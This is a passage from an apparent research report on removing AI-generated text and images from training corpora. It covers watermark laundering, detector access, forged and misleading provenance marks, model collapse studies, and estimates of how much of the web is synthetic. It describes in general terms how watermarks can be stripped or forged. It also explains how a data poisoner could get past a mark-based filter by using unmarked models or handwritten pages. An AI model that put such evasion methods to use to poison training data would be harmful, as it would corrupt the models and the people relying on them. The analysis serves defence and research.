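Platforms have given people who earn money from AI-generated content a financial reason to hide its origin. YouTube has demonetised AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). By June it had also terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August. A marketing firm counted seven platforms that limit, label or demote content made entirely by AI (relayed in Gupta, 2026, *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*).

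Removing a watermark only partly protects launderers, because platforms also look for AI content in other ways. YouTube has tested surveys that ask viewers, who can't see watermarks, to flag "AI slop". Creators who never show their faces complained that YouTube's crackdown penalised them too, which suggests that YouTube judged a channel's style at least as much as any mark. Launderers therefore have more reason to change how the content looks or reads. For text, that usually means rewriting it, which destroys the watermark even if the launderer didn't know it was there.

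Meta, by contrast, has given people a reason to label realistic AI content. It will reduce the reach of Facebook and Instagram accounts that don't disclose it, according to Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*. That makes disclosure the safer choice if Meta catches enough of the accounts that break the rule.

Students have a different reason to hide AI use. Services called humanizers rewrite AI text so that detection software will classify it as human writing, and *DAMAGE* (2025) notes that they advertise mainly to students. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, warned that these tools shift students from merely using AI to "actively concealing it", according to THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025). Turnitin had a commercial interest in giving this warning,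 because it was launching a feature to catch humanized text. Most essays go to a teacher and never appear on a public web page, so students probably add little to a web crawl. People who run websites can use the same services, and their use matters more for training data.

None of these people gains anything by getting past a corpus builder's filter, so a student or a YouTube channel would have no reason to launder more if developers started filtering by marks. Laundering would probably increase if platforms began to base their penalties on marks, and the filter would then catch less.

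Many people don't need to remove marks because their generator adds none. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. The survey predates the European marking duty and counts each generator equally, however many pictures it produces. But it shows that someone who wants unmarked pictures can easily find a way to make them. Running an unmarked model is less work than removing marks from thousands of files, so stricter marking rules may push the most determined users towards such models. That would lower coverage in the recall formula without changing the survival rate.

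The people with a real interest in defeating the filter are poisoners, who plant material in a training corpus to change how the resulting model behaves. They probably contribute a tiny share of the synthetic material on the web, but they could do more harm than that share suggests.

### Why no watermark can be impossible to remove

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as replacing up to a certain number of words. A strong one survives anything an attacker with limited computing power can do without noticeably lowering the content's quality. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible even if the company keeps its key and detector secret.

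The proof starts from the observation that an attacker only needs text of the same quality, not the original text. For example, someone with a marked essay wants an unmarked one that would get the same grade. The proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether one answer to a prompt is at least as good as another. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes to an answer that sometimes preserve its quality, and that a long enough chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

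An attacker who keeps only the changes that preserve quality then wanders through the space of good answers. After enough steps, the current answer no longer depends on where the chain began, and so it no longer depends on the secret key. To the detector it is just another unmarked text, which gets flagged only as often as any unmarked text does. Write ε for the detector's false positive rate. In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability of about

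(1 − ε) / 2

This version divides by two because it makes its assumption only for answers of at least median quality. If the assumption also holds for nearly all the weaker answers, the probability approaches 1 − ε.

A corpus filter needs a very low false positive rate, which helps an attacker who wants to remove the mark. If a detector flags only one unmarked text in a thousand, then for a typical key 99.9% of the good alternative answers are unmarked, and the attacker could end up with any of them.

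The second assumption is more doubtful. Some prompts have only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, so no chain of small changes can lead to another good answer. But a company can't watermark such an answer either. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that watermarking and the attack both require many possible good answers. They expect the first assumption to become easier to satisfy as models get better at judging quality.

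Removing a watermark can still take many attempts and lower quality. The number of attempts grows with the time it takes to wander through all the good answers, and the theorem doesn't give that time for a real essay. Attackers also judge quality imperfectly, so the result may be slightly worse. When Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three research text watermarks, GPT-4 compared the results with the originals on a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no preference. The average was between −0.07 and −0.09, a small loss. For two image watermarks it was −0.09 and −0.14, but they call the image results preliminary because the model making the changes was not much weaker than the one that had generated the pictures. *BitMark* (2025), which describes an image watermark designed for cleaning training data, also found that stronger removal made the pictures worse.

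Young and colleagues cite published work in which attackers have since removed state-of-the-art watermarks from images and audio with little loss of quality. They expect the most advanced attackers, such as states, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Their method of recovering lost manifests is meant for cases involving hobbyists.

The effort of removing a mark deters people who don't care much about removing it, and that is most people on the web. Zhang and colleagues accept this and list keeping AI-generated content out of training data among the uses that weak watermarks can still serve, though they add that such marks "will not foil a determined attacker".

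### Would public detectors help launderers?

Companies keep text detectors private partly because someone trying to remove a mark could test each draft until the mark was gone. This also keeps corpus builders from using the detectors. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a public detector would help with removal in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, using answers of about 360 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

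Rewriting the whole answer without access to the detector removed the mark 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the watermark. With access to a detector that returned only yes or no, which is all a training-data filter needs, the range rose to 81% to 99%, and the rewritten text stayed slightly closer to the original. With a detector that published a score for every word, removal rates were 99.5% or more.

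Milis and colleagues propose dividing the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one of them. Anyone could then check text, but the public detector would need longer passages because it would have only part of the signal. The company could compare the two halves, which are about equally strong in genuine marked text. An imbalance would suggest that someone had tampered with the public half. The team did the work at Meta, which already has a two-key watermark in TextSeal.

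### Marks that make human work look synthetic

People forge marks mainly to discredit something or someone. A forger might make a real photograph look AI-generated, or put a company's watermark on a defamatory text to blame its chatbot. A filter would then drop the photograph or text from the training data, although the forger probably wasn't thinking about training data.

Forging a text watermark without access to a detector is very hard. In tests by Milis and colleagues, such attempts succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, not far above the 0.1% expected by chance. A yes-or-no detector raised the maximum only to 1.1%, but word-by-word scores raised it to 79%. With the divided key, the public detector flagged almost every text from the strongest forgery as watermarked, but the company caught most of them by comparing the two halves. A corpus builder with only the public half couldn't make that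 comparison and would drop the forged texts.

A genuine mark can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but a checker that reports only "AI-generated or modified" makes the whole scene look fake. A filter that relied only on the watermark would drop the photograph.

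Some people might mark their own work falsely. An illustrator who objects to AI training could write the IPTC value for AI-generated content into every picture, since that field doesn't have to be signed, and a filter that relied on it would leave those pictures out. But some platforms would then label the pictures "AI", which few illustrators would welcome.

Forgery would have to be common to affect a corpus as a whole. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a filter already drops 100,000 of every 100 million unmarked pictures by chance, and forgers would have to mark another 100,000 to double that loss. They could do more damage by targeting a single site. If a builder drops whole websites once enough pages look marked, someone could get a forum removed by posting a lot of marked text there.

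### Manifests that leave out the AI

A valid C2PA signature doesn't show that the manifest is true or complete. The standard doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, or editing software to look for a watermark before it signs. *Authenticated Contradictions* tested what follows from this. The researchers generated 500 pictures and made seven sets of them:

| What the 500 pictures in each set had | Number of sets | Caught by reading the manifest | Caught by the watermark |
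| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No marks | 1 | No | No |
| A watermark only | 1 | No | Yes |
| A watermark and a manifest that disclosed AI | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A watermark and a valid manifest that mentioned only human editing | 4 | No | Yes |

Three of the last four sets had also gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. When the researchers submitted the same picture to the public Content Credentials checking tool with different manifests, the tool showed it as AI-generated or human-edited depending on the manifest. The tool did not check for the watermark. It warned that it didn't recognise the certificate, which the researchers had issued themselves, but a certificate from a recognised authority would have avoided the warning.

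Checking both layers together sorted all 3,500 pictures correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory marks. But all 3,500 were synthetic, and the 500 without marks counted as correct because they were sorted as having none, so a filter would have kept them. It would have removed the other 3,000, but so would a filter that checked only the watermark. A filter that read only manifests would have removed 500 of those 3,000.

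The test was also easy for the watermark. The detector needed to read 75% of the hidden bits correctly, and it read 90% even in the worst damaged picture. The test used one very robust watermark, and nobody tried to remove it. If someone had removed it, the misleading manifest would have been the only mark left, and checking both layers would have found no contradiction.

Signatures can also be false. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a Nikon camera signed an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but in 2026 an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. The C2PA standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Version 2.3 adopted some of the changes Golaszewski and colleagues suggested, but version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns.

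A corpus builder should therefore check the watermark even when a valid manifest attributes the content to a camera or a human editor. A manifest that labels content as AI-generated is more trustworthy, since few people would lie about that.

### Average-case and worst-case filtering

How much laundering matters depends on what the filter is for. If *w*ᵢ is the share of synthetic material that comes from one group of people and *r*ᵢ is the filter's recall on that group's material, then

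average recall = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

worst-case recall = the smallest *r*ᵢ

A developer who wants less synthetic data in the corpus cares about the filter's average recall. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of synthetic pictures come from people who don't hide the origin, and the filter catches 40% of those. The other 10% come from people who do hide it, and the filter catches 5% of those. Average recall is then 36.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points lower than if no one hid the origin.

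If 60% of synthetic material came from people who want to hide its origin, average recall would fall to 19%. Much of the synthetic text in a crawl could plausibly come from websites that publish it in bulk for advertising money. Their operators have a motive to hide its origin, and the easiest way to do so is to use a model without a watermark. Pictures are probably less affected, since many come from ordinary users of ChatGPT and Gemini who don't know about the marks.

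A developer who wants to keep out a poisoner cares about the filter's worst-case recall, which is close to zero. A poisoner can pick whichever source of text or pictures the filter handles worst, so average recall is almost useless for predicting how many of their pages it will catch. Suppose a filter caught 90% of all synthetic material and the poisoner didn't try to evade it. They would have to publish about 3,000 pages to get 300 into the corpus, which is inconvenient but feasible. If they used a model that doesn't mark its output, 300 would be enough. They could also write the pages by hand, and then even a perfect filter for AI-generated text would let them through.

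## How much synthetic material can a training corpus hold before models suffer?

Research so far does not support a single safe share of synthetic data. In some experiments models deteriorate within a few rounds of training on synthetic data, and in others they learn faster when a third of the data is synthetic. The results depend heavily on the kind of synthetic data used, whether the researchers kept the human data, and what they compared the new models with.

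### Models trained on their predecessors' output

The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of that text, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it write another, and repeated the process for nine generations.

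They measured the decline with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real Wikipedia text had cut OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Without that text, the later models lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimated from graphs in an earlier version of the study that the later models' perplexity was 12.5% to 50% higher than the first model's. On any of these readings, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before its extra training.

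The text itself got much worse. The original model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled sentences about architecture. The fifth generation continued the same passage with a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

Much of the harm comes from sampling. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions an unusual fact, and a model writes 10,000 new documents. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mentions the fact. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn it. Rare material therefore disappears first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

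The experiment was harsher than real training in two ways. The models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so reduces variety, and the researchers discarded all the human text after the first generation. In a second version, they gave each generation a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference.

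Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must preserve access to human data and need some way to distinguish it from model output, but they left open how to track that output at scale.

### Replacing human data or adding to it

Developers usually add new training data to the old rather than replace it, so corpora grow. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Each model then wrote as many stories as the original dataset contained, and the next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

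When new stories replaced the old ones, the models predicted real stories worse with each generation. When the stories accumulated instead, the error stayed level or fell. Having more data did not fully explain this difference, because replacement models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

The same team proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is 1, later errors grow as follows:

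| What each new model trains on | Error after *n* models | After 10 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the latest model's output, always the same amount | *n* | 10 |
| Only the latest model's output, in growing amounts | About 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* | About 2.9 |
| The original data and every model's output so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*n*² | 1.55 |

In the last row, the data added in round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the total, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. These additions sum to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however many models follow.

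Accumulation prevents a runaway decline, but it does not make the synthetic data useful. After ten models the corpus is ten times its original size and 90% synthetic, and the error is 55% higher than it would be after training on the original real data alone. Ten times as much real data would have cut the error to about a tenth. Xing, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Caveats of AI Autophagy*, object that a stable error does not help much if the model is already unacceptably bad when the error stabilises.

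Image generators did less well than text models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a sequence of small image generators on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When they added synthetic images to the earlier data, the error still rose, though far more slowly than when they replaced that data, and the later generators stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories.

The web also contains output from many different models, and a model can improve by training on another's output. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) trained one Llama model on science questions and another on school mathematics, then trained both on a shared pool of their output. When half the data in each update was synthetic, both 3-billion-parameter models did about as well on their own subject after eight rounds as at the start, and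 they improved on the other's subject because the pool contained material they had never seen. When all the new data was synthetic, the mathematics model's error on its own subject rose from 1.0 to 1.3.

But the models' answers became less varied. In a smaller pair of models, the similarity between their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. Without synthetic data it fell slightly. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on 12,500 examples a round, so their results may not carry over to pretraining. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* offers some theoretical support. In this 2026 analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources.

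### Strong model collapse

A model can avoid getting worse and still stop improving. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied what more data is worth when a fixed share of it is synthetic. They also used linear regression, and for large datasets their result is approximately

error ≈ σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of quantities the model has to learn, σ² the noise in the data and *p* the synthetic share. The term *c*² measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. The first part of the error shrinks as *n* grows but the second does not, so extra data cannot bring the error below the second part unless the synthetic share falls.

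With σ² and *c*² both equal to 1, the floor matters at very different dataset sizes:

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples per learned quantity at which the floor equals the remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 11 |

This is the source of the often repeated claim that 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the figure as 0.1%. The formula has a floor at any share above zero, so neither number is a threshold. At 1%, a developer would notice the floor only with a very large amount of data relative to the size of the problem.

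The floor is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so even an imperfect filter that only halves the share cuts the floor to a quarter. Giving synthetic examples less weight would also help, but it requires knowing which examples are synthetic, and Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight approaches zero as the data grows.

The evidence from neural networks is more limited. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, more synthetic data slowed the gains from extra examples until they stopped, and the effect faded only as the synthetic share approached zero. They also trained a 124-million-parameter language model on mixtures of original and synthetic stories. The synthetic data delayed the gains, but they did not observe the plateau they expected.

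Another weakness of both groups' language experiments is that the "real" children's stories were themselves generated, by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one case and by the open model Mixtral in the other. The stories were also simple by design, so the tests provide little evidence about what happens to the rare facts and unusual phrasing in human writing.

### What counts as collapse

These results are compatible because the two groups asked different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error doesn't grow without limit over successive models if data accumulates, while Dohmatob and colleagues found that the error stops falling as data grows if the synthetic share stays constant. In the accumulation formula, the error also levels off, at 64% above that of the first model, even though the corpus grows forever.

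Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some refer to any increase in average error, others to an increase without limit, and others to lost variety, invented material or smaller gains from extra data. In one case, two groups disagreed about the same graph, in which a face generator's score on a standard measure of distance from real pictures doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the score had worsened at all, and the other said the generator had avoided collapse because the score had stopped worsening.

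Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline in practice. In the simplest model of collapse, the number of generations before all variety disappears grows with the amount of data, so they calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. They consider the loss of rare material a real danger but don't know how much of it models will lose. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent.

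Average error can hide this loss, because a model's overall score will barely change if the corpus contains a little less about a minority language or a rare disease. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises a related problem with averages. A developer trains one sequence of models and needs to know how likely that sequence is to go wrong, which an average over many sequences may not show.

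### What an imperfect detector is worth

None of these experiments includes a filter that misses some synthetic items. Kanabar and Gastpar analysed that case mathematically in *Minimax bounds for watermarked and masked recursive discrete distribution estimation* (2026). Their task is to estimate how often each item on a fixed list occurs, like working out the odds of a loaded die from its rolls. A minimax bound gives the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee.

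The first batch of samples is entirely real. In each later batch of *n* samples, a share α is real, and the rest are generated from the previous round's estimate. A detector labels every sample as real or synthetic, with known error probabilities. The estimator also uses the true value of α, which a corpus builder would have to guess.

Kanabar and Gastpar express the results as an effective sample size, the number of purely real samples that would give about the same accuracy. Apart from constant factors, a batch of *n* samples, of which a fraction *α* are real, is worth *n*α² without any marks and *n*α with perfect ones. A batch of a million samples that is 10% real is therefore worth only 10,000 real samples if nobody can tell which are real. The synthetic samples repeat the previous estimate and add random variation, which obscures the information in the real ones.

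Consider a watermark detector that never flags real samples but misses a share ε of the synthetic ones, so that its recall is 1 − ε. Their general formula then becomes

effective sample size = *n*α × α / (α + (1 − α)ε)

The fraction is the share of real samples among those the filter keeps. For a million samples, this gives:

| Real share of the batch | No filter | Filter misses half | Filter misses 10% | Filter misses 1% | Perfect filter |
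| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 250,000 | 333,000 | 455,000 | 495,000 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 18,200 | 52,600 | 91,700 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 917 | 5,025 | 10,000 |

A filter that misses half of the synthetic samples is useful when half the batch is real, but barely helps when only 1% is. As the real share shrinks towards zero, marks help substantially only if the miss rate shrinks with it. The bound covers every estimation method, so a better one can't avoid this.

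Suppose that each round adds a million real samples while the whole batch doubles, from 2 million samples in the first round to about a billion in the tenth. Without marks, the ten rounds together are worth about 1 million real samples. A filter that always catches 90% of the synthetic samples raises this to 3.2 million, and a perfect filter raises it to 10 million. Even with the 90% filter, the million real samples added in the tenth round are worth fewer than 10,000.

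A detector that sometimes gave no verdict but never made a mistake would do much better. If it correctly identified half of all samples and abstained on the rest, a million samples, 1% of them real, would be worth about 5,050 real samples, against 198 with a watermark filter that misses half of the synthetic ones. But the detector would have to confirm that some items are real, and a missing watermark doesn't show that an item is real.

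When synthetic data grows extremely fast, the known estimation methods fall short of what the bounds allow. Kanabar and Gastpar narrow this gap with a technique called masking. The estimator occasionally publishes a distribution that contains only one item, so any other item in the next batch must be real. No company would release a model that always gave the same answer, and Kanabar and Gastpar acknowledge that masking would also work less well if the batch included samples from other models.

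The analysis is probably pessimistic about real corpora. It treats synthetic samples as repetitions of what the estimator has already learned, but a web page written by another company's model may contain something new. It also ignores that people choose which AI answers to publish. The table is therefore more useful for comparing filters than for predicting a language model's performance.

### Synthetic data that developers choose

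Developers also deliberately train on synthetic text. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from generated "textbooks". In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested the practice at Meta by training more than 1,000 language models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. Their synthetic text came from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which either rewrote Common Crawl pages or wrote textbook chapters from keywords or outlines taken from the crawl.

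| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
| --- | --- |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |

The useful share of rewritten text settled at about 30%, far above the 1% in the strong-collapse analysis. But the rewritten pages still contained facts from the original web pages, and the prompts asked for clear, well-organised writing. The comparison also somewhat favoured synthetic text because the web text was unfiltered, so a developer who had already removed spam and badly written pages might gain less. The advantage of the textbook mixture seemed to shrink in larger models, and all the tests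 covered a single round of training.

Kang and colleagues do not contradict the case for a filter, since developers who generate their own training data know its source and can control how much they use. The concern is synthetic material that arrives in a crawl unlabelled and in unknown amounts, after people have chosen it for reasons other than training. Some of it is as useful as rewritten web pages and some repeats the same generic article many times, but a filter based on marks would remove both.

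Choosing the best synthetic text can reduce its variety, so quality filters are not a complete answer. In an experiment described by Xing and colleagues, Guo and colleagues discarded the 20% of generated sentences that scored lowest for acceptable language before each new round. The remaining text was cleaner, but the models lost variety faster. Corpus pipelines that favour fluent, well-organised pages, as *Olmo 3* does, could have a similar effect if much of the fluent text comes from a few models.

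### What a filter would have to achieve

For text, experiments suggest that a moderate share of good synthetic material does little harm in a single round. Meta's tests found that a mix with one-third synthetic data helped, and tests by Vu and colleagues found that a half-synthetic mix caused little or no loss on the models' own subjects. These results don't establish a limit for web pretraining, since the first team chose its synthetic data carefully and the second only fine-tuned existing models. In October 2025 Kang and colleagues still described large-scale evidence from practical pretraining as limited. Newer models trained on later crawls have continued to improve, but their developers also used more computing power and better filtering, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm the synthetic pages did.

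For images, Xing and colleagues report that Hataya and colleagues added generated pictures to datasets the size of ImageNet and COCO, two standard research collections. Models trained on the mixture performed worse, by an amount that depended on the task and the share of generated pictures. They were also less reliable on pictures unlike those in the training data. A share tolerable for one task may therefore be too high for another, and better generators could change these limits.

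Any safe share would have to depend on the quality of the synthetic items, the size of the dataset and how much loss of rare material a developer accepts. The minimax formula avoids the need for a threshold by measuring how much of the real data's value survives. Assuming that synthetic items add nothing useful, a filter would need this recall:

| Synthetic share before filtering | Recall needed to keep half the value of the real data | Recall needed to keep 90% |
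| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | None | None |
| 20% | None | 56% |
| 50% | None | 89% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

If synthetic pages teach a model something, the required recall is lower. If the developer cares most about rare facts and unusual styles, average value is the wrong measure, and even a corpus that meets these targets may have lost some of those facts and styles. In either case, a filter with fixed recall becomes less adequate as the synthetic share of the web grows.

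## How much synthetic material would a filter based on marks remove?

A filter based on marks would remove little of the synthetic text now on the web. An AI company that filters out only text with its own watermarks might lower the synthetic share of a recent English crawl from 30% to 28%. If the big companies marked most AI text and shared their detectors, the share might fall to about 16%. For pictures, the result depends mainly on who builds the filter, because Google can run the SynthID detector over a whole corpus and almost nobody else can.

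### How much web text is synthetic?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots starting in January 2019. They used software that judges a text by its style. Open Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, scored every page, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, also scored the English ones.

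The team corrected for both programs' errors. Pages from before 2022 are nearly all human work, so they show how often each program wrongly flags human writing. Labelled test sets show how often each program misses AI text.

The share varied widely around the 24% average, from 33% for pages only in English to 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com addresses but 6% on .edu and .gov ones. The few hundred most heavily linked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, had 12%, while the small sites that make up nine tenths of all domains had 27.5%. A corpus builder who favours well-known sites therefore starts with less synthetic text.

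Other studies counted different things. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran Open Pangram on 10,000 English pages from a July 2026 crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new pages from the Internet Archive up to May 2025 and tested the longest English paragraph on each. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites using 15 pages from each.

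| Source | What it counts | Synthetic share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages online in August 2026 | 24% (English only: 33%) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online in July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages among these with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |
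| He and Govindan | English websites made mostly of AI text, January to July 2026 | At least 21% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is surprising because both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share that the program flagged, without correcting for AI pages it missed. That alone would explain the gap only if Open Pangram missed about 70% of AI pages, so something else probably contributed.

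Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, and only 58% of the pages in the archive had enough. If that rate held for English pages and the short ones contained no AI text, 33% of the longer pages would be 19% of all English pages. Corpus builders also discard very short pages, so the 33% estimate is probably more relevant to them.

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, since most of the old pages are still online. Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract visitors, counted only articles and lists, which people often publish in bulk to win search traffic. It found that the share of new articles written mainly by AI had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages was rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because if half of new pages and a quarter of existing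 ones are synthetic, each new batch raises the overall share.

Estimates of the synthetic share depend as much on the definition of "AI-generated" as on the method. In a post to a web standards mailing list, Gandon (2026) cites an analysis of 900,000 new pages by the software company Ahrefs, which classed 2.5% as purely AI-written, 71.7% as a mixture and 25.8% as purely human. The synthetic share is 74.2% if mixed pages count as synthetic and 2.5% if they do not.

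Most of these estimates depend on Pangram's detectors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. He and Govindan used Binoculars instead, and they call their figure a lower bound because cheap open detectors miss text from the newest models.

The text calculations below assume that 30% of pages are AI-generated, close to Visokay and colleagues' figure for English pages. The AI share of a corpus's words would differ if AI pages were longer or shorter than human ones.

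### The share left after filtering

Let *p* be the synthetic share before filtering, *R* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The synthetic share afterwards is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *R*) / [*p*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line is the synthetic material that the filter misses. The bottom line adds the human material that it keeps. Dividing synthetic by human material gives a simpler form:

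*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *R*) / (1 − *f*)

A corpus that is 30% synthetic has about 43 synthetic pages for every 100 human ones. A filter that catches half of the synthetic pages leaves about 21 for every 100 human ones, or 18% of the remaining corpus. To cut the synthetic share from 30% to 10%, the filter would have to catch about 74% of the synthetic pages, and to cut it to 1%, about 98%.

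False positives remove human text that a builder could have used, but they barely change the remaining synthetic share. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human pages also flags about 1% of the synthetic pages without a readable mark, so the two losses roughly cancel out. The formula leaves out these synthetic pages flagged by chance. Including them would change the results below by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

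### Text

Suppose that an AI company screens a crawl for its own watermark. Assume that its models wrote 30% of the synthetic text, that half of this text was marked at the start, and that 60% of those marks are still detectable. Then

*R* = 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 9%

With a false positive rate of 1%, the synthetic share falls from 30% to 28.3%. In a crawl of 10 billion pages, the filter removes 270 million of the 3 billion synthetic pages and 70 million of the 7 billion human ones.

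None of the three inputs was measured. The 60% allows for some editing. In OpenAI's tests, editing destroyed most marks once a quarter of the words had changed. Half is too high a figure for OpenAI's coverage today, because ChatGPT's text has no watermark by default outside the EU.

Improving one input at a time shows which of them holds the company back most:

| Change | Recall | Synthetic share left |
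| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9% | 28.3% |
| All of the company's marks survive | 15% | 26.9% |
| The company marks all of its text | 18% | 26.2% |
| The company can also read its rivals' marks, and they mark as much as it does | 30% | 23.3% |

The filter is limited most by lack of access to rivals' detectors. An agreement to share them would help this company more than a better watermark would, but even with every detector, the filter would leave most synthetic text in place.

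A more optimistic case assumes that all companies share their detectors, that 70% of synthetic text has a watermark and that 80% of the watermarks survive. The filter then removes 56% of the synthetic text, and the synthetic share of the remaining data falls to 16.0%. Coverage is now the main limit, since marking all synthetic text would lower that share to 8.0%, while perfect survival would lower it only to 11.5%.

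This case is far from current practice. Aaronson, a computer scientist who had earlier proposed a similar watermark, notes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that Google DeepMind "heavily restricted" who may check for Gemini's text watermark. No existing crawl could reach 70% coverage either. The August 2026 snapshot that Visokay and colleagues used was made as Anthropic was starting to mark Claude's text and before OpenAI announced textGrain, so nearly all the text watermarks in it must be Gemini's. If Gemini wrote 10% of the synthetic text and 60% of its marks survive, Google's recall would be 6%, leaving 28.9%. Every other company's recall would be close to zero.

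New marking rules will change these figures slowly because old pages stay online. Suppose every synthetic page published since August 2026 had a watermark, and the synthetic share of pages kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year from 24%. By August 2027 the share would be 32%, but only about a quarter of the synthetic pages would have a mark. With shared detectors and 80% survival, a filter would reduce the 32% to about 28%, still more than the 24% in the unfiltered 2026 crawl. By August 2028, it would reduce the share from 40% to about 31%. The marked share of synthetic pages would rise faster if marked pages replaced many old synthetic ones.

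The starting share also changes the result, and the published estimates differ widely:

| Synthetic share before filtering | Left if a company reads only its own marks (9% recall) | Left if all companies share detectors (56% recall) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| 24% | 22.5% | 12.3% |
| 35% | 33.1% | 19.3% |
| 50% | 47.9% | 30.8% |

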